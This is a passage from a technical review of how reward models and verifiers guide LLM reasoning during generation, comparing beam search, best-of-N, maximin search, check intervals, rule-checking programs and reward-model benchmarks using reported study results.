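The algorithm also doesn't go back to segments it has already kept. Once the wrong year is in the prefix, the reward model scores it with the rest of the text at every later check. If the year keeps lowering the score, the system rejects and rewrites the newest segment, which may contain nothing wrong.

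## Does using a reward model to choose between partial answers help or harm?

Cascade Reward Sampling compares one segment at a time with a required score. More commonly, the policy writes several versions of the next step, and a reward model's scores determine which to continue. A good step then only has to score higher than the alternatives. But the search never returns to a discarded step, so one bad ranking can keep it from reaching the right answer.

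In experiments, using a reward model to choose between partial answers usually beats a single unguided answer in mathematics. It often does no better than simpler ways of using a reward model that use less computation. Outside mathematics, one version did worse than no guidance.

### Step-level beam search

The standard method, step-level beam search, works as follows:

1. The policy writes K versions of the first step.
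2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The search keeps the b highest-scoring prefixes and discards the rest.
4. The policy continues each kept prefix in K/b ways, which gives K new candidates. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the b solutions are complete.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the search discards 56 of 64 candidates at every step. With b = 1, it follows a single path, as in the experiment where guidance hurt reasoning models. A prefix is viable if the policy can still reach the right answer from it. Once the search has discarded every viable prefix, it can't succeed.

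### Guided search against plain repetition

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with sampling complete solutions. The policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). Some searches used a value model trained on final outcomes, and others used a process reward model trained on automatically labelled steps.

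To test performance on unfamiliar problems, they left level 4 or level 5 problems out of training and then tested DeepSeekMath on the missing level. The policy had not trained on that level either, so the problems were unfamiliar to both models.

They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH with DeepSeekMath as the policy.

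| Test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
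| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance gave better results in every comparison with one solution but worse results in every comparison with 32. With the value model, guidance fell steadily further behind as problems got harder, and leaving a difficulty level out of training widened the gap. With the process model, leaving a level out made little difference, perhaps because its results on hard problems were already poor. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing step labels weakened this model.

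The search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished, so when it did better with one solution, it had generated roughly eight times as much text as the other method. It also generated far more text with 32 solutions, which makes it more striking that it did worse there.

### Where the right answers went

Yu and colleagues then looked for the point where failed searches went wrong, using the value model with K = 64 and b = 8. They had the policy finish each candidate prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted the prefix as viable if any attempt reached the right answer.

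A search can fail because the policy proposes no viable prefix, or because the value model ranks all the viable ones too low to keep. Ranking failures accounted for 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the policy and the problems. They were most common when only a small share of the candidates were viable.

Increasing the number of candidate first steps to 256 gave more problems a viable candidate, but the value model's success at keeping one improved little, levelled off or even fell. Rejecting a correct step in beam search can therefore leave no viable prefix to continue from, which is worse than the wasted time that PRISM's developers accepted.

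Yu and colleagues drew prefixes at random, with higher-scoring prefixes more likely to be drawn, instead of keeping only the top scorers. The scores estimate a chance of success between 0 and 1, so at their highest setting, the best possible prefix was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than the worst. This nearly uniform draw still kept a viable prefix more often than keeping the top scorers did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on each of the left-out levels.

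A nearly random choice could not have beaten the ranking if the value model's errors were independent and viable prefixes tended to score higher. The top-ranked prefixes must often have included ones that were wrong in similar ways, or the value model must have systematically underrated viable prefixes.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage, the chance that at least one solution is correct, tends to be higher when the solutions vary. Thirty-two independent solutions can each start differently, while 32 solutions from a beam search often share their early steps. If those shared steps are wrong, all 32 solutions fail.

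A user who needs one answer also has to pick it out of the 32. Suppose repeated sampling produces a right answer on 80% of problems, and a reward model selects it 75% of the time. The user gets a right answer on 60% of problems. If guided search produces a right answer on only 65% of problems but the final choice succeeds 95% of the time, the user gets a right answer on about 62%. Yu and colleagues note that coverage equals real performance only when something can identify the right solution with certainty, such as a proof checker.

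Their results therefore show that pruning throws away right answers that repetition would have found. They don't show that the final answer gets worse.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured final answers in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with its matching process reward model, on 23 collections of problems. They tried beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and greedy best-first search. Monte Carlo tree search explores a partial solution by completing it in several ways, then uses the scores of the completed solutions to decide where to explore next. Greedy best-first search always continues the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree.

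| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 1 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. Monte Carlo tree search had a low average because of one collection of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that collection, the averages would be 73.0% and 72.6%. Greedy best-first search did badly partly because it finished only about half of its solutions.

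Guidance during writing thus achieved about the same accuracy as scoring complete solutions, but took much more computation. On 79.8% of problems, at least one of the eight unguided solutions was right, so the reward model also failed to select many right answers when scoring complete solutions.

Cinquin and colleagues found that the score of a partial solution predicted the correctness of the final answer less well at earlier steps. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is inevitable, since an early step doesn't settle the outcome. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike the two collections in the reward model's training data.

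### The luckiest error wins

Choosing the highest score favours candidates that the reward model happens to overrate. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this effect for step-by-step search. They write the score of a prefix as

score = true value + bias + noise

where the noise is a random error, independent for each prefix and normally distributed. A search that keeps one prefix goes wrong whenever any non-viable prefix outscores all the viable ones. Each extra non-viable candidate is another chance for a large error in the wrong direction.

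Suppose there is one viable prefix, its true value is 1 point higher than its rivals', there is no bias, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Against one rival, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The rival wins with probability

Φ(−1/√2) ≈ 0.24

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With more rivals, the viable prefix has to beat the luckiest of them.

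| Rivals | Search picks a wrong prefix | Random choice would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | 75% |
| 7 | 61% | 88% |
| 15 | 74% | 94% |

Keeping several prefixes helps. If the search keeps the top four of the 16 candidates, it loses the viable one about 39% of the time instead of 74%. Joo and Klabjan prove that keeping more prefixes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the search still fails when enough wrong prefixes score high by chance at the same step.

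The risk accumulates over a long solution. If each step has a 5% chance of discarding every viable prefix, the chance that one remains after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This can happen even if the noise doesn't grow, and their analysis assumes that it shrinks towards the end of the solution.

### Can luck alone make guidance harmful?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use a similar argument to derive a limit on the useful number of candidates:

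n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Here Δ is the true advantage of the right candidate and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If both equal 1, n is about 2.6. For larger n, they expect search to reduce accuracy.

The table above doesn't support such a strict limit. With 16 candidates, the search finds the viable prefix only 26% of the time, but that is still four times as often as a random choice. When errors are independent and equally spread, a higher score is always some evidence of a better prefix, however many candidates there are. The failure rate rises in the example because only wrong candidates are added, whereas a policy that writes more steps will also write more good ones. Errors of this kind can waste search effort, but the chosen step will be worse on average than an unguided one only if the reward model's errors favour wrong steps.

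In another experiment by Dalal and colleagues, the choice of scorer made a large difference. Three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, from mathematics to medicine. One search scored steps by perplexity, a measure of the policy's confidence based on the probability it assigns to its own text. The other used a process reward model. The table compares a single unguided answer with the widest searches, which kept four of 16 candidates at each step.

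| Policy | Scored by the policy's confidence | Scored by the process model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Selecting for confidence did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it, although the margins of error on the two drops are wide. On one biology question, the search rejected the correct path because its confidence score was 0.009 lower. A search that rewards confidence will tend to select the policy's confident errors.

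The process model helped all three policies. But the experiment did not compare guided search with best-of-N or majority voting with the same amount of compute, and those methods matched or beat guided search in other studies.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

The argument about lucky errors treats each error as independent, but similar prefixes probably fool a reward model in similar ways. Joo and Klabjan designed their remedy, maximin search, for these shared errors. Instead of keeping the m highest scorers, it keeps the set of m prefixes that maximises

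sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set)

The sum counts each pair of prefixes in both orders and pairs every prefix with itself. The search computes similarity from the reward model's internal values, and it is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones. B reflects how large the reward model's errors might be.

Suppose B is 1 and the search must keep two prefixes. Two nearly identical prefixes that score 0.9 each have a total of 1.8 and a penalty of √4 = 2, which leaves −0.2. Two unrelated prefixes that score 0.9 and 0.5 have a total of 1.4 and a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, which leaves about −0.01. The search keeps the unrelated pair because its result is higher. If the reward model has overrated one line of reasoning, the other may remain in the search.

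If similar prefixes have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain. Maximin search then picks the set with the highest guaranteed value, hence its name. The guarantee depends on B, which the method estimates from how much the step scores vary within a solution.

Joo and Klabjan tested two small policies on four mathematics benchmarks, with both 16 and 64 candidates. They report that maximin search improved on ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average and did better than the other methods in 14 of the 16 settings.

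The percentages are relative gains, and the largest come from AIME, which has only 30 problems per test. In one case accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88% but only about two more problems solved. The MATH-500 results are a better guide because that test has 500 problems. Maximin search did better in ten of the 14 settings and tied in the other four.

| Policy and candidates | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
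|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary guided search again did about as well as best-of-N or worse. Maximin search beat both every time, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. It needs no retraining and adds almost no running time.

In another test on 100 problems, the researchers added random noise to the scores. With moderate noise, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the smaller loss is about one problem, and the paper gives the noise-free accuracy of ordinary search as 76% in one place and 71% in another.

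### Guidance combined with a vote

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write five solutions independently, with a reward model influencing each step, and then takes a majority vote on the final answer. Because the solutions are independent, an overrated prefix in one can't spread to the others.

The policy proposes a step, and the method accepts it with probability

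(V × Q)^α

V is a process reward model's estimate that the step is correct, and Q is a value model's estimate that the solution will succeed from there. The exponent α sets how much the method relies on these estimates. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.7, the method accepts the step 63% of the time with α = 1 and about 10% of the time with α = 5. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with higher scores, so unlike Cascade Reward Sampling, it never gets stuck proposing the same step.

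The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on five benchmarks. The process model was trained on MATH problems, so the other four benchmarks, including ScienceQA, differed more from its training data.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided answer | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| Vote over 25 answers | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% |
| Vote over 25 answers, weighted by the process model | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% |
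| Beam search using V | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Beam search using Q | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Beam search using Q, then a vote | 79.0% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% |

Beam search using V is the clearest case of harm. It raised accuracy on MATH by 6.8 points but lowered it on ScienceQA by 11.2. It also did worse than a single unguided answer on commonsense and logic questions. A preference for variety can't explain the drop, because accuracy was measured on one final answer.

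One cause is that a step can be correct without being useful. In one problem about a sequence of numbers, beam search kept adding steps that calculated the next terms. The process model scored every step at or near 1, although the solution never reached the argument it needed. The value model penalises steps that make no progress, which is why beam search did much better with Q.

Much of the new method's advantage comes from voting. Beam search averaged 60.8% when it also used both scores and a final vote, and independent sampling added another 2.3 points at α = 10 and 1.1 at α = 5. Fadeeva and colleagues also measured how much the wording of solutions differed on 100 MATH problems, with 0 meaning identical. The figure was 0.49 for unguided solutions, 0.28 for their method and 0.15 for beam search using V.

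The gains were smaller in other experiments. With a Gemma policy, the best version of the method scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for the weighted vote over 25 answers. With a Llama policy, it beat the best beam search by 2.2 points but generated about twice as much text. Scoring also takes a lot of computation. In the main experiment, the reward models were much larger than the policy, and the method used an estimated six and a half times as much computation as the plain vote over 25 answers.

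Guidance can also overturn a correct majority vote. One ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. The unguided vote was correct, but the process model gave higher scores to solutions that compared the meanings of the words, and the guided solutions ended with the answer "no".

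When the policy makes an error nearly every time, the vote can undo what guidance achieves. In the earlier bridge example, the policy proposes the right year only 3% of the time, so the probability that at least one of five proposals has the right year is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Even with a perfect reward model, which chooses the right year whenever it appears, only about 14% of solutions would have it. A majority of the five solutions would have the right year only about 2% of the time, slightly less often than a single unguided answer.

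## How often should generation be checked, and which errors do such checks miss?

Beam search scores its candidates after every step, and each round of scoring could discard the last viable prefix. Checking only every few steps reduces this risk but gives an early error more time to affect the rest of the answer. In experiments on mathematics, stronger policies did better with a check every two or three steps, while a weaker one needed a check at every step. Changing the interval doesn't help with an error that the verifier always misses, so the information available to the verifier can matter more than how often it runs.

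### Why frequent checks can pay

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, explain the case for frequent checks with the old image of a monkey typing at random until it reproduces Shakespeare. Suppose a policy must produce 12 particular decimal digits and can only guess, while a perfect verifier reports whether everything since the last check is right. With one check at the end, the policy needs 10¹² attempts on average. With a check every three digits, each group takes 1,000 attempts, so all four take 4,000. With a check after each digit, the total is 12 × 10 = 120. For L symbols, A equally likely options per symbol and a check every g symbols, the formula is

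attempts = (L / g) × A^g

The advantage of frequent checking shrinks as the policy improves. A policy that gets each digit right 99% of the time writes 13.5 digits on average with one final check and 12.1 with a check after each digit. Checking after each digit shortens the text by a tenth but needs about eleven times as many checks.

Checking more often can lower accuracy if the verifier is worse at judging single steps than whole solutions. Suppose a solution has 12 steps, the policy gets each step right 90% of the time, and it rewrites any segment the verifier rejects. The verifier rejects 80% of segments that contain an error and 5% of those that don't, independently on each attempt. Without checks, 28% of solutions are right. One final check raises this to 65%, a check every three steps to 74%, and a check at every step to 76%. But if the verifier catches only 50% of errors when it judges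 single steps, checking every step gives 51%. It would have to catch about 69% of wrong steps to match one final check. If the policy gets 99% of steps right and the verifier still catches 80% of errors at either interval, checking every step and checking once at the end both give about 97%.

### Variable-Granularity Search

To compare intervals, Chen and colleagues built Variable-Granularity Search, which repeats three operations:

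1. The verifier scores all candidate prefixes, and the search keeps the best few.
2. The policy extends each kept prefix by g − 1 steps, without writing alternatives.
3. The policy writes several versions of the next step for each extended prefix, and these become the new candidates.

When g = 1, the second operation does nothing, and the method is ordinary beam search. When g equals the length of a whole solution, Chen and colleagues treat the method as best-of-N.

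A larger g also reduces how much the search explores. With four versions per branching point, beam search writes four steps for every step of progress on each path when g = 1, but only two when g = 3, because it writes two unbranched steps and then four versions of the third. If one of the unbranched steps contains an error, all four versions inherit it, and the search can remove it only by dropping the whole path. Changing g therefore changes both the number of alternatives and the frequency of checks, so the experiments can't fully separate their effects.

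The table shows which interval gave the highest peak accuracy on competition problems from the MATH collection. A step ends at a blank line.

| Policy | Process reward model | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion parameters | Every 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7 billion parameters | Every 2 steps |
| Llama-3.2-3B, not specialised in mathematics | 1.5 billion parameters | Every step |

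With the strongest policy, checking every three steps scored about 88% on MATH-500, while checking every step scored 87.5% and used roughly four times as much computation. Many of the extra checks added little information, since more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. When computation was limited, though, checking every step tended to work better.

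The effect of difficulty was less consistent. On harder levels of MATH, the search had to check more often to keep at least 95% of the accuracy it reached when checking every step. But on AIME, a harder competition, all three pairings tended to do better with sparser checks once they had enough computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems may need broader exploration, or that the reward model's step scores may be less useful there. The second explanation would match the calculation above, in which frequent checks backfire when the verifier judges single steps badly.

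They also chose an interval for each difficulty level using 250 separate problems. With these intervals, the search scored 90.1% to 90.4% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% to 89.3% for beam search, and used little more than half the computation. A beam search variant designed to keep more varied solutions came within two to five problems, out of 500, of this search's score. The method relied on the dataset's difficulty labels, which a user with a new problem would have to estimate.

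Improving the verifier may help more than checking more often. With plenty of computation, Chen and colleagues got higher accuracy by checking every two steps with the larger reward model than by checking every step with the smaller one. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared checks every five steps with checks only at the end, for agents that operate computers and websites. An ordinary model used as the verifier gave modest gains on either schedule, while an improved verifier gave substantial gains on both, and slightly larger ones with frequent checks. Another reason to check agents early is that an action such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo.

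### An attempt to calculate the best interval

In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, or GRACE, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) try to derive the best interval from the budget, the difficulty of the problem and the verifier's accuracy. Their g runs the other way, from 0 for one check of the whole solution to 1 for a check at every step. A budget C pays for

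N = C / (cost of a solution + c₀ + c₁g)

candidates, where c₀ and c₁ set the cost of checking. Finer checks leave money for fewer candidates, but the analysis assumes that they are more accurate. The best g balances these two effects. If finer checks were no more accurate, the balance would always favour one check at the end.

The formula for success has a serious flaw. It is

1 − (1 − δ)^N × (1 − P)

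where δ is the chance that a single solution is right and P is the chance that the verifier selects a right one. With δ = 0.5 and four candidates, the formula gives 94% even if P is 0, when the verifier never selects a right solution. It also counts only complete solutions, so it leaves out the saving from stopping a bad solution early, which was the point of the monkey example.

The experiments are more informative than the theory. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 problems.

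| Problems | Candidates | Best-of-N, scoring whole solutions | Beam search, scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Krasniqi and colleagues conclude that step scores do better on both easy and hard problems when the budget is large, but their own figures show step scores still behind on easy problems. The two methods also used different reward models, so the interval may not explain the whole difference. The advantage of step scores on hard problems agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on MATH but not on AIME.

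### From a flag to a correction

A search can only choose among the steps that the policy proposes. Other systems tell the policy that something is wrong and let it try again. Given that an error is present, the chance of correcting it is

P(the verifier flags it in time) × P(the policy then writes something different) × P(the replacement is right)

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If the three values are 60%, 50% and 40%, the system corrects 12% of errors. A perfect verifier would raise this only to 20%.

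The policy's internal confidence mainly affects the second factor. A policy that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge 97% of the time will usually write the same year again if the system only deletes it. Telling the policy that the year is wrong changes the prefix, which may make it choose another year, though that year can also be wrong.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) provides figures for algebra. Its system extracts equations from the policy's working and uses a program to compare the two sides of each numerically. If they differ, the system deletes any text after the faulty line and adds a sentence that marks the line as incorrect and gives the two values. The policy then continues from that sentence. Three open models attempted 2,700 problems five times each.

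| Policy | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The program found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Of the answers with a violation, 21% to 51% became right after the intervention, a figure that combines the second and third factors. Even a model at the top of both ranges would have had only about 37% of its wrong answers corrected.

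For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved in one to three of four other attempts. It improved little on problems it had failed all four times. Elimelech and colleagues point out that the system gives the policy no new knowledge or strategy. The program also checks each equation without reference to the question, so it passes a valid calculation based on a misreading or a false premise.

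### How false alarms accumulate

Each check can also interrupt a correct answer. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct prefixes, independently at each check, a correct answer passes 40 checks with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The verifier would therefore interrupt about 55% of correct answers at least once. To reduce that share to 5%, it could wrongly reject only about 0.13% of correct prefixes at each check.

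A reward model's mistakes at successive checks of an answer are unlikely to be independent, because each prefix contains the one before it. If the mistakes all fell on the same answers, the reward model would interrupt only 2% of correct answers, but it would interrupt those at every check. The actual percentage depends on how strongly the scores at different checks are correlated, so developers have to measure it on whole answers.

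The harm from flagging a right answer depends on what the system does next. In the algebra experiment, the program flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, although only 37.6% were wrong, so at least 15% of all the answers were flagged but right. Some of those flags may have marked real slips that the policy later repaired. Interrupting flagged answers still raised their accuracy by 10.2 points, so the benefit of the useful interruptions outweighed the harm of the unnecessary ones. A system that abandoned every flagged answer would have lost the right ones.

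Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, limit the false alarm rate over a whole run of an agent. At each step, a classifier uses the verifier's scores so far to estimate s, the chance that the run will succeed. If π is the overall success rate, the alarm value is

((1 − s) / s) × (π / (1 − π))

The alarm value estimates how much more common such scores are in failed runs than in successful ones. If half of all runs succeed and s falls to 0.2, the alarm value is 4. If these values were exact, raising an alarm only at 20 or above would keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however many checks there were. Because the values are estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold using the highest alarm value from each of a set of successful runs. The method needs at least 59 successful runs for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

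The guarantee applies to runs like those in the calibration set, so it may not hold for unfamiliar text. It also doesn't ensure that the check catches any particular share of errors. If the verifier gives a confident error the same scores as a right answer, the alarm value stays low.

Another way to limit the damage is to send doubtful cases to a slower but more reliable check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best rules for doing this use two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the reliable check. A wrong answer still gets through if the reward model overrates it enough to score it above the upper threshold.

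Repeating a check helps only if later checks can catch errors that earlier ones missed. If each check independently caught 20% of errors, ten checks would catch 89%. But if the reward model always detects the same fifth of errors and never detects the rest, ten checks still catch only 20%. For example, a reward model that has learned the wrong year for the bridge will give that year a good score in every longer prefix, because it lacks the information needed to catch the error.

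### Programs that check rules

In some tasks, explicit rules supply that information. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check a policy's work while it writes. For puzzles, the system runs a check after every 40 paragraph breaks. A separate copy of the policy extracts the facts the programs need, such as the moves made so far in a maze, while the original keeps writing. If a program finds a violation, the system deletes everything written since the check began, adds a message about the violation and restarts the policy from that point. After five failed corrections, it withholds the answer, which Cascade Reward Sampling cannot do. Before an agent changes stored data, the system waits for the check to finish.

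Bhat and colleagues compared this with running programs only on the final answer, allowing up to four attempts in each case. The policy was a version of Qwen3-30B trained for long reasoning.

| Task | Check final answers only | Check during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Questions about a map | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing programs | 64.0% | 76.5% |
| Making 24 from given numbers | 99.5% | 99.5% |

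On the maze and map tasks, the policy wrote no more text with answer-only checks than with no checks, so the final check must have rejected almost nothing. Much of the gain probably comes from checking the intermediate moves as well as the answer. In the task of making 24, a program can fully check the final answer, which is a formula. Checking earlier didn't improve accuracy on that task, but it reduced the amount of text by about a third.

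The messages also changed the policy's likely answers. In the maze task, the average probability of the right option rose from 0.40 to 0.88 after the first message. Across all messages, the average rise was 33 percentage points for mazes but only 8 for maps, so a correct flag doesn't always lead to a correct answer.

Results for a simulated telephone company's support agent depended heavily on the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the company's policy document into checking programs, and the researchers then added more checks.

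| Checks | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the policy document | 42.1% |
| Also rules found by examining the agent's runs | 71.1% |
| Also a list of actions that the request requires | 87.7% |

Most of the gain came from requirements missing from the document. In one case, the document allowed a data refill of at most 2 GB, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Another version of the system, which generated programs with machine-checked proofs that each program matched a formal statement of its rule, scored 83.8%. Such proofs can't show that the list of rules is complete. On a separate safety benchmark, vague rules sometimes led the checks to block actions that the agent needed for legitimate tasks.

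For two rules that programs could check completely from the logs, the system caught every violation and the policy corrected each one, raising compliance from 62% to 100%. All three factors in the correction formula were therefore 1. But a learned reward model may have no precise rule to apply and no specific violation to report.

### Checks against written evidence

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks factual reasoning against documents. Each question comes with ten passages and requires combining facts from several of them, for example to decide which of two films had the older director. The policy writes one fact or inference at a time, and a separate verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for this task, checks whether the passages support it. If they don't, the verifier returns the type of error, an explanation and guidance for the next attempt, with up to three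 retries.

Accuracy averaged 76.7% without checks and 85.6% with the verifier across five policies and three sets of questions. When the policies checked their own steps, accuracy fell to 75.2%. With two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, the verifier raised accuracy by about 3 points, or roughly ten questions out of 300. Kwon and colleagues had removed questions whose passages didn't appear to support the answer, so the tests favoured a method that relies on those passages.

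The verifier's guidance raised the score more than explaining the error did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.6% without checks, 77.9% when the verifier only explained the error, and 85.4% when the verifier only gave guidance.

Guidance can include directions such as which passage to use or what to compare next, so part of the gain comes from a second model helping to solve the problem. That may be why all five policies finished between 84% and 86% after starting between 67% and 81%. Some policies also failed to follow correct guidance, and accuracy stopped improving after about three retries.

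The method depends on having the right passages. When the researchers removed one essential passage, accuracy averaged 44.9% across three policies. They then trained the verifier to recognise missing evidence and write a search query, and the retrieved passages raised accuracy to 85.8%. In the bridge example, a passage giving the opening year would expose the error however confident the policy was.

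### Errors with nothing to point at

Some of a policy's errors are omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took sound explanations of moral judgements about images and introduced one of three kinds of error: an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. They showed the explanations to 800 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Inserted error | Caught by people | Caught by models |
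|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30% to 68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70% to 94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50% to 88% |

Repeating the check caught far fewer omissions than independent calls would have. In a test with five calls per explanation, a single call caught an omission 28.4% of the time. At that rate, five independent calls would catch about 81% of omissions at least once, but the five actual calls caught only 42%. The check caught contradictions every time.

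Checks during generation can also miss omissions. Suppose a question asks for all solutions of x² = 3x, and the policy divides both sides by x and writes x = 3. Substituting 3 gives 9 = 9, so the line passes a numerical check even though the solution x = 0 is missing. Even a verifier that has the full list of solutions can't yet call the answer incomplete, because the policy might add x = 0 in the next line. The omission becomes definite only when the answer ends, and a system that checks only the newest segment may not compare the whole answer with the question at that point.

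Asking specifically about omissions can help a model catch more of them. Park and colleagues found that models caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, both with a false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised the catch rate to 90%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 50%. The study tested general models following instructions, and used artificial errors, so the rates may differ for trained reward models and for a policy's own omissions.

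The telephone company experiment suggests a more direct remedy. Its last set of checks began with a list of the actions that the customer's request required, so a program could report any that were missing. Adding that list to the other rules raised the score from 71.1% to 87.7%, but the list alone reached only 38.7%.

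## What test would show whether these errors are caught?

Studies of reward models have rarely separated the errors a policy repeats from those that vary. The standard benchmarks don't separate them either, and their developers select and label answers in ways that tend to remove errors many models share. A direct test would sort a policy's own errors by the policy's internal confidence, and it would need more of these errors than most benchmarks could supply.

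### What the main benchmarks contain

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most of them test whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. The task in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is to find the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses correct solutions that GPT-4o rewrote to contain particular kinds of error. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the task of finding the first wrong step to science and logic.

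| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Models that wrote the text | Results split by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Natural and prompted | 20 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Area |
| *ProcessBench* | Natural | 12 Qwen and Llama models | Source of the problem |
| *PRMBench* | Inserted | Mainly GPT-4o, editing existing solutions | Type of error |
| *LSR-Ben* | Natural | 15 models, 4 of them closed | Subject and type of error |

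None of the four splits its results by the policy's internal confidence. *PRMBench* tests expressed confidence instead, with a category for false statements in confident wording. Fourteen open process reward models averaged 64.2 on it, their best result among the eight kinds of inserted error, so confident wording didn't make these errors especially hard to catch. However, GPT-4o supplied the wording, and the test doesn't show whether any policy would make such errors.

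Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. For the factuality questions in *RewardBench 2*, some wrong answers came from models answering normally and others from models told to make subtle mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural.

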